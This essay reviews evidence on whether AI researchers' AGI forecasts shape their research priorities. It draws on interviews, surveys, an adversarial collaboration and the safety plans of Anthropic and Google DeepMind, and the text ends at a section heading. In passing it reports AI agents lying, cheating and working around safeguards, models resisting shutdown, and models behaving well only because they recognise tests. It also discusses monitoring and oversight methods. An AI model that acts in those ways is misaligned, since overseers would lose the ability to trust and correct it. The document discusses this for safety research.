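Researchers who expect AGI worry about somewhat different things from those who doubt it. Their forecasts may lead them to take up certain problems. Their work may instead shape their forecasts, because they read what their colleagues read and want to believe that their work matters. Or something else, such as their training or employer, may influence both. All three explanations can be true of the same field, and even of the same person at different points in a career.

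Three explanations for the link between researchers' forecasts and their work lead to different predictions about what happens when a forecast changes. Suppose a computer-vision researcher brings her date for AGI forward from 2060 to 2035. If forecasts shape priorities, she should be more likely to change projects over the next few years than a similar colleague who still expects 2060. If work shapes forecasts, the change of work should come first, and people who join a safety team should move towards their new colleagues' dates after they arrive. If training or employer explains both, the link should weaken or vanish among people with the same training and employer, and her new date alone should not change her work.

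A single survey can't show whether a change of forecast changes what researchers do, because it records forecasts and priorities at the same time. The best evidence would come from an experiment that changed some researchers' forecasts, left others' alone, and recorded what both groups worked on a year or two later. Failing that, a study could follow the same people for several years, before and after an event such as the release of ChatGPT. Two existing studies provide part of this evidence. Vael Gates talked to machine-learning researchers about risks from advanced AI and asked them months later what had changed, and the Forecasting Research Institute had people with opposite forecasts argue for eight weeks.

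### Gates's interviews with 97 researchers

In February and early March 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT, Gates spoke to 97 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Sixty-six worked only in universities, 38 were doctoral students and 87 were men.

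Gates asked each researcher whether and when AI might be able to replace all current human jobs, including those of scientists and chief executives, and then presented two arguments. One, the alignment argument, was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down.

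Seventy-three researchers said at some point that AGI would arrive, though few expected it soon. Of these, 32% said within 50 years, 40% said in 50 to 200 years, 18% said later still, and 28% gave a very wide range (some gave more than one answer). Researchers who expected AGI were more likely to accept the alignment argument, with a correlation of 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Most people who accepted the argument expected AGI, but many who expected AGI rejected the argument. Acceptance was lower among people who said 50 to 200 years than among those who gave earlier or later dates, so it did not rise steadily as the expected date came closer. Expecting AGI looks like a precondition for worrying about alignment, but it does not seem to be enough on its own.

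Interest in doing alignment research is a closer measure of what researchers do. The published percentages imply that 16 of the 45 researchers who expected AGI and answered the question were interested in such work or already did it, compared with none of the five who thought AGI would never come. With only five people in the second group, a result like this would occur about one time in eight even if expectations made no difference. Gates also tended to skip the question with people who had dismissed AGI or the arguments, to spare them frustration. Among those who expected AGI, interest was lower the later they expected it, and all three people already working on alignment expected it within 50 years.

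Among people who answered both questions, those who accepted the alignment argument were about as likely to be interested in alignment or already working on it (32%) as those who rejected it (31%). The sceptics whom Gates did ask may have been unusually open-minded, which would hide a real difference. But many people found the argument sound and still didn't want to work on the problem. They pointed to their existing priorities, skills and positions, or wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems. Nearly all the interested researchers said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive, none of which an earlier date for AGI supplies.

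At the end of July, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take a new action in their work. So at least 30 people reported a lasting effect on their beliefs but no new action.

The 12 who acted had all either told Gates that they were not interested in alignment research or given no answer. Of the 13 who had expressed interest, 11 replied to the email, and none of them had taken a new action. In this group, expressing interest did not predict action. Interested researchers may have acted less often only by chance, because Gates's team compared so many pairs of answers. Gates also concluded that knowing a researcher's timeline did not help predict whether the interview would have an effect.

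The follow-up is weak evidence that the interview caused the changes researchers reported. Gates did not contact a comparison group of researchers who had not been interviewed, so nobody can say how many would have changed their minds anyway. Some may have said yes out of courtesy to someone they had talked to for an hour. The yes-or-no question about beliefs also did not record which beliefs had changed or in which direction, so a researcher who had become more sceptical could have answered yes. The 15% figure may therefore be too high an estimate of how many people acted because of the interview. On the other hand, half a year is a short time to redirect a research programme. The randomised reading test in Field's survey did have a comparison group, but it recorded opinions a few minutes after the reading, not changes in researchers' work.

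The interviews suggest that some researchers hold their forecasts loosely. Thirty people said at some point that AGI would not happen, and nine of them also gave a date for it. In the four cases the team checked, they gave the date later in the conversation. Gates's impression was that people who had never thought about AGI before were the most likely to revise their estimates.

### Eight weeks of argument between forecasters

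The forecasts of people who have thought about AGI for a long time are much harder to change. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 22 people with sharply different estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than a trillion dollars a year.

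| | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 11 specialists | 9 superforecasters and 2 specialists |
| Median time spent | 31 hours | 80 hours |
| Median risk by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median risk by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics barely changed their estimates, and the concerned group changed theirs only slightly, for reasons that had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of the six said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

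The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would have an answer by 2030 and whose answer would change their estimate for 2100. A person's present estimate has to be the average of the estimates she would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is:

P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe if yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe if no)

In one of the institute's illustrations, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and the chance of a yes answer at 20%. A yes would lower her estimate of the risk to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. In the matching illustration, a sceptic starts at 1%. A yes would raise her estimate to 3.4%, still far below the concerned participant's 25%, and a no would lower it to 0.4%.

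One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether the research group now called METR would conclude before 2030 that AI systems can operate autonomously, including resisting attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment. By the participants' own numbers, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, so most of the disagreement would remain after the evidence they expected to see by 2030.

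The institute found moderate evidence against the idea that the two groups had simply misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's case well. They disagreed about the longer term: how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned that the arrival of humans had driven many large mammals to extinction, and expected a more intelligent successor to be as dangerous to people. They were also more willing to trust arguments with many theoretical steps.

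Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks participants would mostly take such a change as a sign of surprising new information, but it could not rule out that they would also be influenced by a wish to agree with people they respect.

The study did not record what anyone worked on. The institute also picked participants because they disagreed strongly, so people with milder views might converge more. The study does show how difficult it would be to test directly whether a new forecast changes a researcher's work, because the experiment would first have to change the forecast, and eight weeks of structured argument barely changed the participants' forecasts.

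One participant in the sceptical group wrote that a 1% chance that 60% of humanity will die should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. If researchers decide what to do by asking whether a risk exceeds some threshold, a small change of forecast that crosses the threshold may transform their work, while a large change that doesn't cross it will have no effect. Surveys that look for a steady relationship between forecasts and priorities would then find only a weak one, even if forecasts strongly affected some people.

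### What counts as evidence

A researcher's standard of evidence could shape both her forecast and her choice of research topic. If she gives little weight to arguments about machines that don't yet exist, she will tend to rate the risk from them as low and to choose problems she can measure in existing systems. Her forecast and her work will then match, although neither caused the other.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue for strict standards. They accept that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act, but they point out that governments have to set priorities and don't spend much effort on the risk of an alien invasion. They also think a probability can make speculation look like measurement. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are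 so uncertain*, explains that data are little help because too few people have died because of AI to establish a trend, and a trend would in any case describe current AI, not the future systems that people fear.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because anyone can check who has been accurate about AI progress. That works for questions about next year, but nobody can score a forecast about extinction by 2100 in time to use it. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much to trust someone's forecasts about 2100 because they were right about 2030. But if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, as the sceptics argue, a reassuring estimate is no better founded than an alarming one.

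Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, is very worried about existential risk from AI and strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about it, but she has a good deal of sympathy for their view of evidence. She compares science to a court, which throws out rumours even when they are informative. Scientists exclude some good evidence so that people who start with different assumptions can agree on what remains. This delays consensus. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, and by Cotra's reckoning scientists took about eighty more years to reach something like a consensus. She still doesn't want governments to drop scientific standards in general, because she expects that this would lead to vaccine bans and other harmful policies sooner than to careful regulation of AI.

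She worries that AI moves too fast for this process, with possibly fatal results. METR's randomised trial of the coding tools of early 2025 produced a clear answer, but the method stopped working within a year because the technology had improved. When her colleagues tried to study the tools of late 2025, developers were so afraid of having to do their normal work without AI that they left the study or changed which tasks they worked on.

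If lack of direct evidence is holding researchers back from safety research, new evidence should change their work where argument didn't. Some of Gates's interviewees made this point in 2022, when they asked for examples of alignment problems in existing systems. Cotra writes that there are now thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards to finish a task, and that each new model brings in more researchers who take catastrophic risks seriously. She gives no figures for those researchers, and some may have joined because the field now has more jobs. Interviewing Gates's 97 researchers again would be a good test. If lack of evidence was holding them back, those who asked for examples should have moved towards safety research in greater numbers than those who said they had other interests.

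### Employers, gender, disciplines and communities

Where researchers work could influence both their forecasts and their priorities. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024 and found that 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Views on some other questions differed less by employer. Among the UCL respondents, 47% of academics and 43% of people in industry thought companies should need a creator's explicit permission to train AI on text or images. Karanam notes that the share who named existential risk, 3% overall, was also much the same in both groups. Employment seems to affect people's trust in companies more than it affects which dangers they fear.

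Employers can also keep a researcher from working on what she thinks is important. A majority of the people O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed thought the technology industry has too much influence over the priorities of AI research. Someone may become convinced that alignment is urgent but keep improving a recommendation system because her employer pays her to. The effect of the forecast on her priorities would then appear in a survey of opinions but not in a study of her publications.

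Gender differences are larger. In Pew's survey, 63% of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next two decades, compared with 36% of female experts. Among men, 53% were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 30% of women. Women in the UCL survey also named bias more often than men did, so gender is associated with both expectations and worries, as it would be if it influenced both. O'Donovan and colleagues had predicted such differences based on feminist sociology, which holds that people in marginalised groups notice different problems because of their position in society. The differences could also arise because women and men may work in different branches of AI, and the percentages alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

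Views differed by discipline in Gates's interviews. Of 19 researchers in computer vision, 57% did not accept the alignment argument, compared with 18% of 17 researchers who worked on safety, privacy, fairness and related subjects. Vision researchers were also less likely to expect AGI. The groups are small, but the timing suggests that discipline influences these views, since most people choose a specialism early in their careers, often before they have thought much about AGI. *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) cites research that found a similar divide over nanotechnology. Physicists and chemists thought the benefits clearly outweighed the risks, while toxicologists and social scientists saw the two as comparable.

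Bao surveyed 2,352 AI scientists at American institutions in March and April 2022, 8% of those she contacted. They rated how likely AI was to bring various benefits, such as better health, and various harms, such as displacing workers or giving some people too much power. Bao, Calice and Brossard later grouped the scientists by their patterns of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the largest group (40.9%) expected both high benefits and high risks, while 28.8% had ambiguous views, 20.6% were plainly positive, 9.5% were sceptical and almost none were indifferent. Sorting researchers into optimists and pessimists would therefore misdescribe the largest group, and knowing that a scientist expects great benefits is little help in predicting whether she also expects great harm.

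Bao also asked how likely the scientists were to bring ideas from social science into their own AI research, which is one way to make a system more responsible. Their answers depended on their views of social science and of working with people from other disciplines, not on the risks and benefits they expected from AI. Those expectations did affect their guesses about what *most other* AI scientists would do. Researchers seem to follow their professional preferences in their own plans but assume that their colleagues respond to AI's likely effects.

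This is the most direct comparison so far between expectations and other influences on a responsible practice, and expectations seem to matter less. But the scientists only estimated what they would do. Respect for social science is also so close to a willingness to use it that Bao may partly have measured one attitude twice. The questions covered AI's social effects but not AGI or its timing, which might matter more for a practice such as alignment research.

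Communities can pass on forecasts and priorities together. If newcomers learn both at the same time, the two will go together even if nobody reasons from one to the other. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues studied the AI safety community in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), where an *epistemic culture* is roughly a community's shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge. O'Donovan and colleagues cite the study to support their claim that AI safety has put existential and speculative risks ahead of more immediate harms that fall unequally on different people. A description of a community's priorities can't show whether newcomers acquire their forecasts and priorities together, because people who already expect advanced AI soon may also seek the community out.

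Funding raises the same difficulty. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, paid for the adversarial collaboration, and its staff helped to find the concerned participants, so funding, social ties and opinions were connected before the study began. A funder could separate these influences by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant for safety research with those who narrowly missed one. Both groups should have had similar forecasts when they applied. If the winners later expected AGI sooner than the others, the work would have changed their forecasts.

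### Whether the people closest to AI are the least certain

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that there is "more uncertainty among the researchers who are closest to the technology". They take the idea from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who called it the *certainty trough*. People who build a technology know its weaknesses and have doubts about it, while those who use or promote it without seeing how it is made are the most confident. Opponents and outsiders are also doubtful, so uncertainty is lowest at a middle distance from the technology. If this holds for AI, confident forecasts should come mainly from people in that middle group, and governments should give those forecasts less weight.

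The UCL survey doesn't really test this. The 4,000 researchers had a wide range of worries, but each could still be sure of their own view. The survey also compared researchers mainly with the British public, not with people at an intermediate distance. On the question about training data, 5% of researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the public, so researchers were more certain on that subject. This result is consistent with MacKenzie's theory, since the public is on the far side of the trough, but it doesn't support the claim.

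All these samples also include few of the people closest to the most capable models. Only 23% of the UCL respondents worked outside universities and research organisations, and that figure includes both government and industry staff. Industry scientists and engineers made up 16.5% of Bao's sample, and 28 of Gates's 97 interviewees worked in industry at least part of the time. Few of these industry participants can have been training frontier models. A university researcher who studies a company's finished model without seeing how the company built it may well be one step removed in MacKenzie's sense. In that case, the UCL sample consists largely of the people he would expect to be most confident, and their doubts would be evidence against his theory.

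Staff at frontier companies also have the most money at stake, and O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone with a financial or political interest in the technology they assess. An engineer at such a company who is confident that AGI is near may have seen results that outsiders haven't, or may be influenced by owning shares. A fair test of the trough would collect date ranges instead of single dates, and compare how wide they are among people who train frontier models, their colleagues in sales and policy, and academics who use the models. The companies would have to let their staff answer, and O'Donovan and colleagues expect such access to become harder to get as more AI research moves into firms with reasons to keep it secret.

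## How timelines affect the choice of safety research

There is little evidence that new forecasts change what researchers work on, but safety researchers have a good reason to take them into account. A method for controlling advanced AI is of little use if researchers finish it only after dangerous systems have arrived. Anyone choosing a project therefore has to weigh how much it would help against the chance that it will be ready in time.

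### The value of finishing in time

Let T be the number of years until the systems that a project concerns arrive. A researcher's timeline gives a probability for each possible value of T. Let d be the number of years the project takes, and b the benefit if the researcher finishes it before the systems arrive. If a late project is worth nothing, its expected value V is the probability of finishing in time multiplied by the benefit:

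V = P(T > d) × b

In a hypothetical example, two researchers, Ruth and Karl, each choose between two projects. Project A takes 2 years and is worth 1 unit of benefit, while Project B takes 10 years and is worth 3. Ruth expects advanced AI much sooner than Karl does.

| | Chance that AI takes more than 2 years | Chance that AI takes more than 10 years | Value of project A | Value of project B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
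| Ruth | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 |
| Karl | 95% | 70% | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 |

Ruth should choose project A and Karl project B, although they agree completely about how much good each project would do.

Project B is the better choice when its expected value is higher:

P(T > 10) × 3 > P(T > 2) × 1, which means P(T > 10) ÷ P(T > 2) > 1/3

The ratio on the left is the chance that AI will take more than ten years, given that it has not arrived within two. It is 0.25 for Ruth and 0.74 for Karl. The switching point is one third because project A is worth a third as much as project B. If Ruth raised her probability that AI will take more than ten years from 20% to 27% and kept everything else the same, she should change projects.

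A change in a researcher's forecast should change her choice of project only if it crosses the switching point, however large the change is. Suppose she thinks that AI, if it has not yet arrived, has the same chance of arriving in each coming year. Her switching point is a chance of about 13% a year, which corresponds to a median arrival date about five years away. She should therefore prefer project B whether her median is 15 or 30 years away.

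Researchers with the same median can also have good reason to choose different projects. For example, two researchers might both put the median eight years away. One is sure that AI will take more than two years and gives only a 10% chance that it will take more than ten, so she should choose project A (1.0 against 0.3). The other is much less certain and puts those two probabilities at 85% and 45%, so he should choose project B (1.35 against 0.85). A survey that recorded only their medians would miss this difference.

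### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives a project no value until it is complete, but most research yields something earlier. Suppose project B would deliver 0.5 of its 3 units after two years and the other 2.5 after ten. For Ruth it would then be worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.9, slightly more than project A. The more useful a project is whether timelines are short or long, the less anyone can infer about a researcher's forecast from her work on it.

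People also have different skills. If Ruth had trained for the kind of work in project B and was only half as productive on project A, A would be worth 0.4 to her and she should choose B. Many of the researchers Gates interviewed gave their existing skills as a reason for not taking up alignment research.

The benefit of one person's work depends on how many others are doing the same thing. If AGI is decades away, thousands of people may still join the field and solve problems that seem neglected now. If it is two years away, most of the people who will ever work on safety are already doing so, and each one's work matters more. *Timelines to what*, a blog post on career choices, credits the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with a similar argument for giving extra weight to early dates.

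The post shows how much the extra weight can matter. In a conversation with its author, Greenblatt put 15% of "decision importance", roughly how much each period should count in a decision, on the years before 2029, 45% on 2029 to 2036, and 40% on later years. The author then assumes that safety work achieves three times as much if AI arrives before 2029 as it does if AI arrives between 2029 and 2036, and a third as much if AI arrives after 2036. Multiplying the shares by these factors and rescaling them to total 100% raises the pre-2029 share from 15% to about 44% and cuts the post-2036 share from 40% to about 13%.

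Greenblatt's shares alone favor taking a master's degree before starting safety work. With the multipliers, starting immediately could do more good, even if the degree would make someone 40% more effective in any given year. *Timelines to what* acknowledges that the multipliers may be "totally wrong", since they come from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question.

Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) defines *leverage* as the impact work would have if a given timeline turned out to be right. Training new researchers or building public support takes years to pay off, so someone suited to that work may achieve more if AGI comes late. A person who thinks that AGI in 2028 would end in disaster whatever anyone did also has a reason to prepare for later dates, because only then could her work make a difference. According to a version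 of the note posted as *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, whether short timelines offer more leverage depends on the problem and the resources available.

A whole field can divide its effort in a way that one person cannot. If progress on each project grew with the square root of the number of people working on it, four times as many people would achieve twice as much. The best division would then put people on A and B in the ratio (V of A ÷ V of B)², because at that ratio an extra person would add equal value to either project. If everyone in the field shared Ruth's forecast, 64% should work on project A and 36% on project B. With Karl's forecast, the shares would be 17% and 83%. If 80% of the field already worked on project A, even Ruth would do more good by joining project B.

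*Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning when nobody can know when advanced AI will arrive, finds more consequences for the field's portfolio of work than for any individual. It is hard to tell how well the current portfolio fits people's forecasts. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests analysing how much of the safety community's effort goes towards each timeline.

The formula also treats the arrival date as fixed. Someone who thinks no technical project can succeed in time may try to delay AI instead, and MIRI has moved from technical research towards public communication.

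### Anthropic's three scenarios

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that AI might have an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade. It put the chance of broadly human-level AI by then at more than 10%, and considered this likely enough to make safety research urgent.

Anthropic chose projects based more on its uncertainty about how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe than on its uncertainty about timelines. It divided the possible levels of difficulty into three scenarios.

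In the optimistic scenario, alignment requires little more than existing techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The main dangers are then deliberate misuse, widespread automation and shifts in international power, and Anthropic said it might turn to helping policymakers with these problems.

In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is possible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. Anthropic's task would be to find safe ways to train powerful systems and share these methods with other developers. Improving existing techniques would achieve a lot if the problem turned out to be fairly easy. If it was harder, the best hope seemed to be *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network into algorithms that people can understand.

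In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people. Anthropic would then gather evidence that safety techniques don't work and raise the alarm, so that governments and other institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI.

The optimistic and pessimistic scenarios may look the same until very powerful systems exist. A model that passes every test could be safe, or it could be behaving well only because it recognises the tests. Anthropic hoped that interpretability would help tell these cases apart, and called it a "big, risky bet". The company spread its work across the scenarios but focused mainly on the intermediate one, where it expected research to make the most difference.

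Anthropic's scenarios concern the formula's benefit b more than its date T. Two researchers might both expect AGI in 2032, but one who is confident of the optimistic scenario has little reason to work on alignment. The date matters because it limits how long people have to find out which scenario they are in.

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the AI systems of the time posed no imminent concern. The public cases Cotra describes of AI agents lying and cheating now count against the most optimistic scenario, though they don't show that making AI safe is impossible. Anthropic also wrote that AI tools were making its researchers more productive, which it described as the beginning of a feedback loop. If METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is right, people have less time to learn how hard it is to make AI safe.

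### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

Timelines affect the choice of methods more directly in Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The paper focuses on AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues are highly uncertain when such AI will arrive but find it plausible by 2030. They set out five assumptions and the research each one supports.

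| Assumption | Research choice |
|---|---|
| Frontier AI will go on using learning and search, with more computing power and data | Safety methods that fit this way of building AI |
| AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level | AI systems that help people judge work they could not assess alone |
| The date is uncertain, and 2030 is plausible | Methods that a developer could quickly apply to current systems |
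| AI may automate research and greatly speed up its own progress | A growing role for AI in safety research, so that people can still react to new problems |
| Abilities will not leap ahead without a matching rise in computing power, data or research effort | Repeated testing as models improve, with more distant risks left for later |

Shah and colleagues call their approach "anytime" because a company should be able to put it in place whenever it becomes necessary. They therefore leave several slower lines of research out of their company's main plan, including agent foundations (theoretical work on how goal-directed systems reason) and formal methods (which use mathematical proof to check how a program will behave). They still think such work deserves investment, because it could provide greater safety if there is time to finish it.

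The assumption that AI will surpass people leads to what the paper calls *amplified oversight*. For example, two copies of a model might each look for flaws in the other's answers and explain them to a human judge, who could then penalise mistakes she would not have found herself. Because this checking takes a lot of resources, a system that needs fewer would monitor most of the model's output and pass on only the most suspicious cases.

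Shah and colleagues use estimates of r, the return on software research, to judge whether AI could speed up its own progress. Roughly, when r is above 1, doubling all the research ever done on a kind of software more than doubles its efficiency. AI that had fully automated its own research could then improve faster and faster, even without more chips. The best data come from computer chess, where r is about 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so a true value of 1 is quite possible. The median estimates for four other fields are above 1, but not by enough to rule out chance. The model behind these figures also exaggerates growth because it ignores the computing power that experiments need. Shah and colleagues conclude that runaway progress is plausible enough to plan for.

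The fifth assumption is that AI progress is continuous relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort, though not necessarily relative to calendar time. If automated researchers did ten years' work in one, progress could look sudden to everyone else and still be in line with the effort behind it. Shah and colleagues looked for tasks on which a model had gone from guessing to more than 90% accuracy in a single step, and found only a few. In the two they describe, that step involved roughly ten times as much computing power, or more. They can accept occasional, moderate surprises in narrow skills. Because they expect nothing worse, they leave the risks specific to superintelligence for later.

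Some of these assumptions would have worse consequences than others if they were wrong. If present methods stopped producing progress, much of the safety work would lose its relevance, but so would the dangers it addresses. If a different kind of AI became dominant, many of the plans would no longer apply and the company would have to rethink its whole approach.

Several of the assumptions already look different. In April 2025 acceleration was a possibility, and METR's findings at Anthropic now suggest that it has begun, sooner than even the AI Futures team expected. The early start is consistent with continuity as Shah and colleagues define it, but it strengthens the case for methods that are ready early.

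Shah and colleagues also put off work on the risk that a system's goals might drift as it learns new concepts during use. They argued that AI was still poor at that kind of learning, citing ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the original version of the benchmark. That score weakens their reason for waiting, though it doesn't show that goals will drift.

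These documents are good evidence of how two companies justify their research, and weaker evidence of what caused it. Shah and colleagues say they also have a practical reason to focus on present methods, since they cannot prepare for AI without some idea of how people will build it. A company that sells language models would probably study how to make them safe even if it expected AGI in 2060. Anthropic concluded that serious safety research needs access to frontier models, which suits a company that builds them. It also acknowledged that its work on AI might bias its view of AI progress.

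### Disagreement among safety researchers

Not everyone in AI safety accepts DeepMind's assumptions. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, about what the first human-level AI would be like, how it might cause a catastrophe and what the community should do. Human-level AI here means a system that does roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a person.

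Seven of the experts thought general intelligence would be much like the language models of the time, but larger and somewhat improved, while four expected something quite different. Adam Gleave, who leads the research organisation FAR AI, pointed out that developers may run out of training data before they reach it. Daniel Filan recalled that many people had once expected general intelligence to resemble AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, and wondered whether people excited about language models were making the same mistake.

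Two of the seven believed that researchers should concentrate on language models, regardless of how likely those models were to lead to human-level AI, because nobody can study a system that doesn't exist yet. The interviewer compares this to watching out for an approaching truck even though heart disease is statistically more likely to kill you. People who reason this way may work on current models without expecting them to become AGI, so their choice of research is weak evidence of their forecasts.

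The experts also disagreed about how fast AI would improve once it could do AI research. Four thought it would probably improve extremely fast, and one thought this unlikely. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, found it highly plausible that the world could go from fairly normal to dangerously out of control in less than a month. Cotra expected the change to take between several months and a couple of years. In two years, researchers could test a method on one generation of AI and correct it for the next, but in a month they would have to rely almost entirely on work they had already done.

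Seven experts accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about inequality, the collapse of institutions or a gradual loss of human influence. Across the group, the most popular research areas were mechanistic interpretability, tests of a model's behaviour that don't look inside it, and governance. The most common criticisms of the community included that it relied too much on theory and had neglected policy in the past.

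The interviewer counted only the views that people brought up, so the ten who didn't endorse the takeover story did not necessarily reject it. Nobody from MIRI or with similar views took part, so the sample leaves out some of the people most pessimistic about alignment. The interviews show that the community is divided, but 17 interviews are too few to show whether people with shorter timelines favour different research.

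### Two surveys of priorities

A larger survey did compare timelines with priorities. In February 2026, before a small invitation-only summit on existential risk, the organisers asked attendees for their forecasts and how they thought the community should use its resources. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of 59 people. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033 and a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The survey defined AGI as AI that can do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical jobs, better and more cheaply than people.

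Respondents rated whether each problem should get more or fewer resources, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Preventing people from using AI to seize power had the highest average rating, +0.78, with 43 of the 59 respondents in favour of more resources. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. Respondents who saw at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2032 leaned towards giving the misalignment problem more resources, while those with later timelines leaned substantially towards giving it fewer.

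This comparison of safety leaders' timelines and priorities is direct but limited. The median date was 2033, so the group with earlier dates can have included at most 29 people. The organisers describe a difference between the groups but report neither group's average, nor a test of whether chance could explain the difference. People with earlier dates also tended to see a higher existential risk, with a correlation of −0.25 between date and risk. In a sample of 59, a correlation that strong in either direction would arise by chance about once in 18 surveys. If the correlation is real, people with earlier dates may favour work on misaligned AI because they think it is more dangerous, rather than because they think there is less time. Respondents also rated what the community should do, which may differ from what they work on themselves.

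One commenter on the survey pointed out that some people probably read the question as assuming a fixed total budget, so that more for one problem meant less for another, while others felt free to raise everything. The same commenter objected that the event drew on a narrow circle and that organisers had recommended essays about human power grabs beforehand. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading them. titotal added that people who expect AGI in the distant future are less likely to become safety leaders. Without them, the survey cannot show how expecting AGI very late affects someone's priorities.

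Most respondents expected AGI by 2035, but only 15% chose technical safety research when asked to pick up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. It ranked tenth out of 14, behind advocacy, policy, campaigns aimed at companies and US-China relations. Some respondents may think technical research already has enough resources, or that laws and agreements could take effect sooner.

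In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew from a list of 105 areas of technical research, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. They rated each area's importance and tractability from 1 to 5. *Importance* meant how far solving the area's main problems would reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or 10 billion dollars in economic damage. *Tractability* meant whether an extra 10 million dollars over two years would bring significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to give each area a score for "promise".

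| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, awareness of being tested and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |

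The exact order means little because only three people rated the top area's importance, and it would have fallen to third if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5. The preference for practical testing is more robust, since six of the ten highest-scoring areas concern better tests for dangerous abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues did not design the survey to test whether researchers' timelines influence their rankings. The rankings combine the answers of everyone who rated an area, regardless of when they expected AGI. Respondents, including any who expected AGI in 2060, rated tractability by what could be done in two years. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this puts slow research at a disadvantage. Eight areas scored high on importance but low on tractability, including secure hardware and supply chains and efforts to understand how models reason internally. O'Brien and colleagues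 suggest that these areas need larger programmes lasting several years.

A follow-up could ask the same experts for their full timelines, their ratings of each area over both two and ten years, and which areas they would fund. If timelines drive priorities, experts who expect AGI soon should give the ten-year ratings little weight in their funding choices, and those who expect it late should give them much more.

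## Why research on present harms and research on future systems are largely separate

Safety researchers belong to one field even when they disagree about when AGI will arrive. AI ethics researchers mostly study harm from systems already in use, and they seldom write about safety research or publish with safety researchers. Publication records show that the two fields are separate, though less sharply than the best-known figures suggest. There is much less evidence that different forecasts cause the separation, although they are an obvious explanation, since people who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to study it.

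### How rarely each field discusses the other

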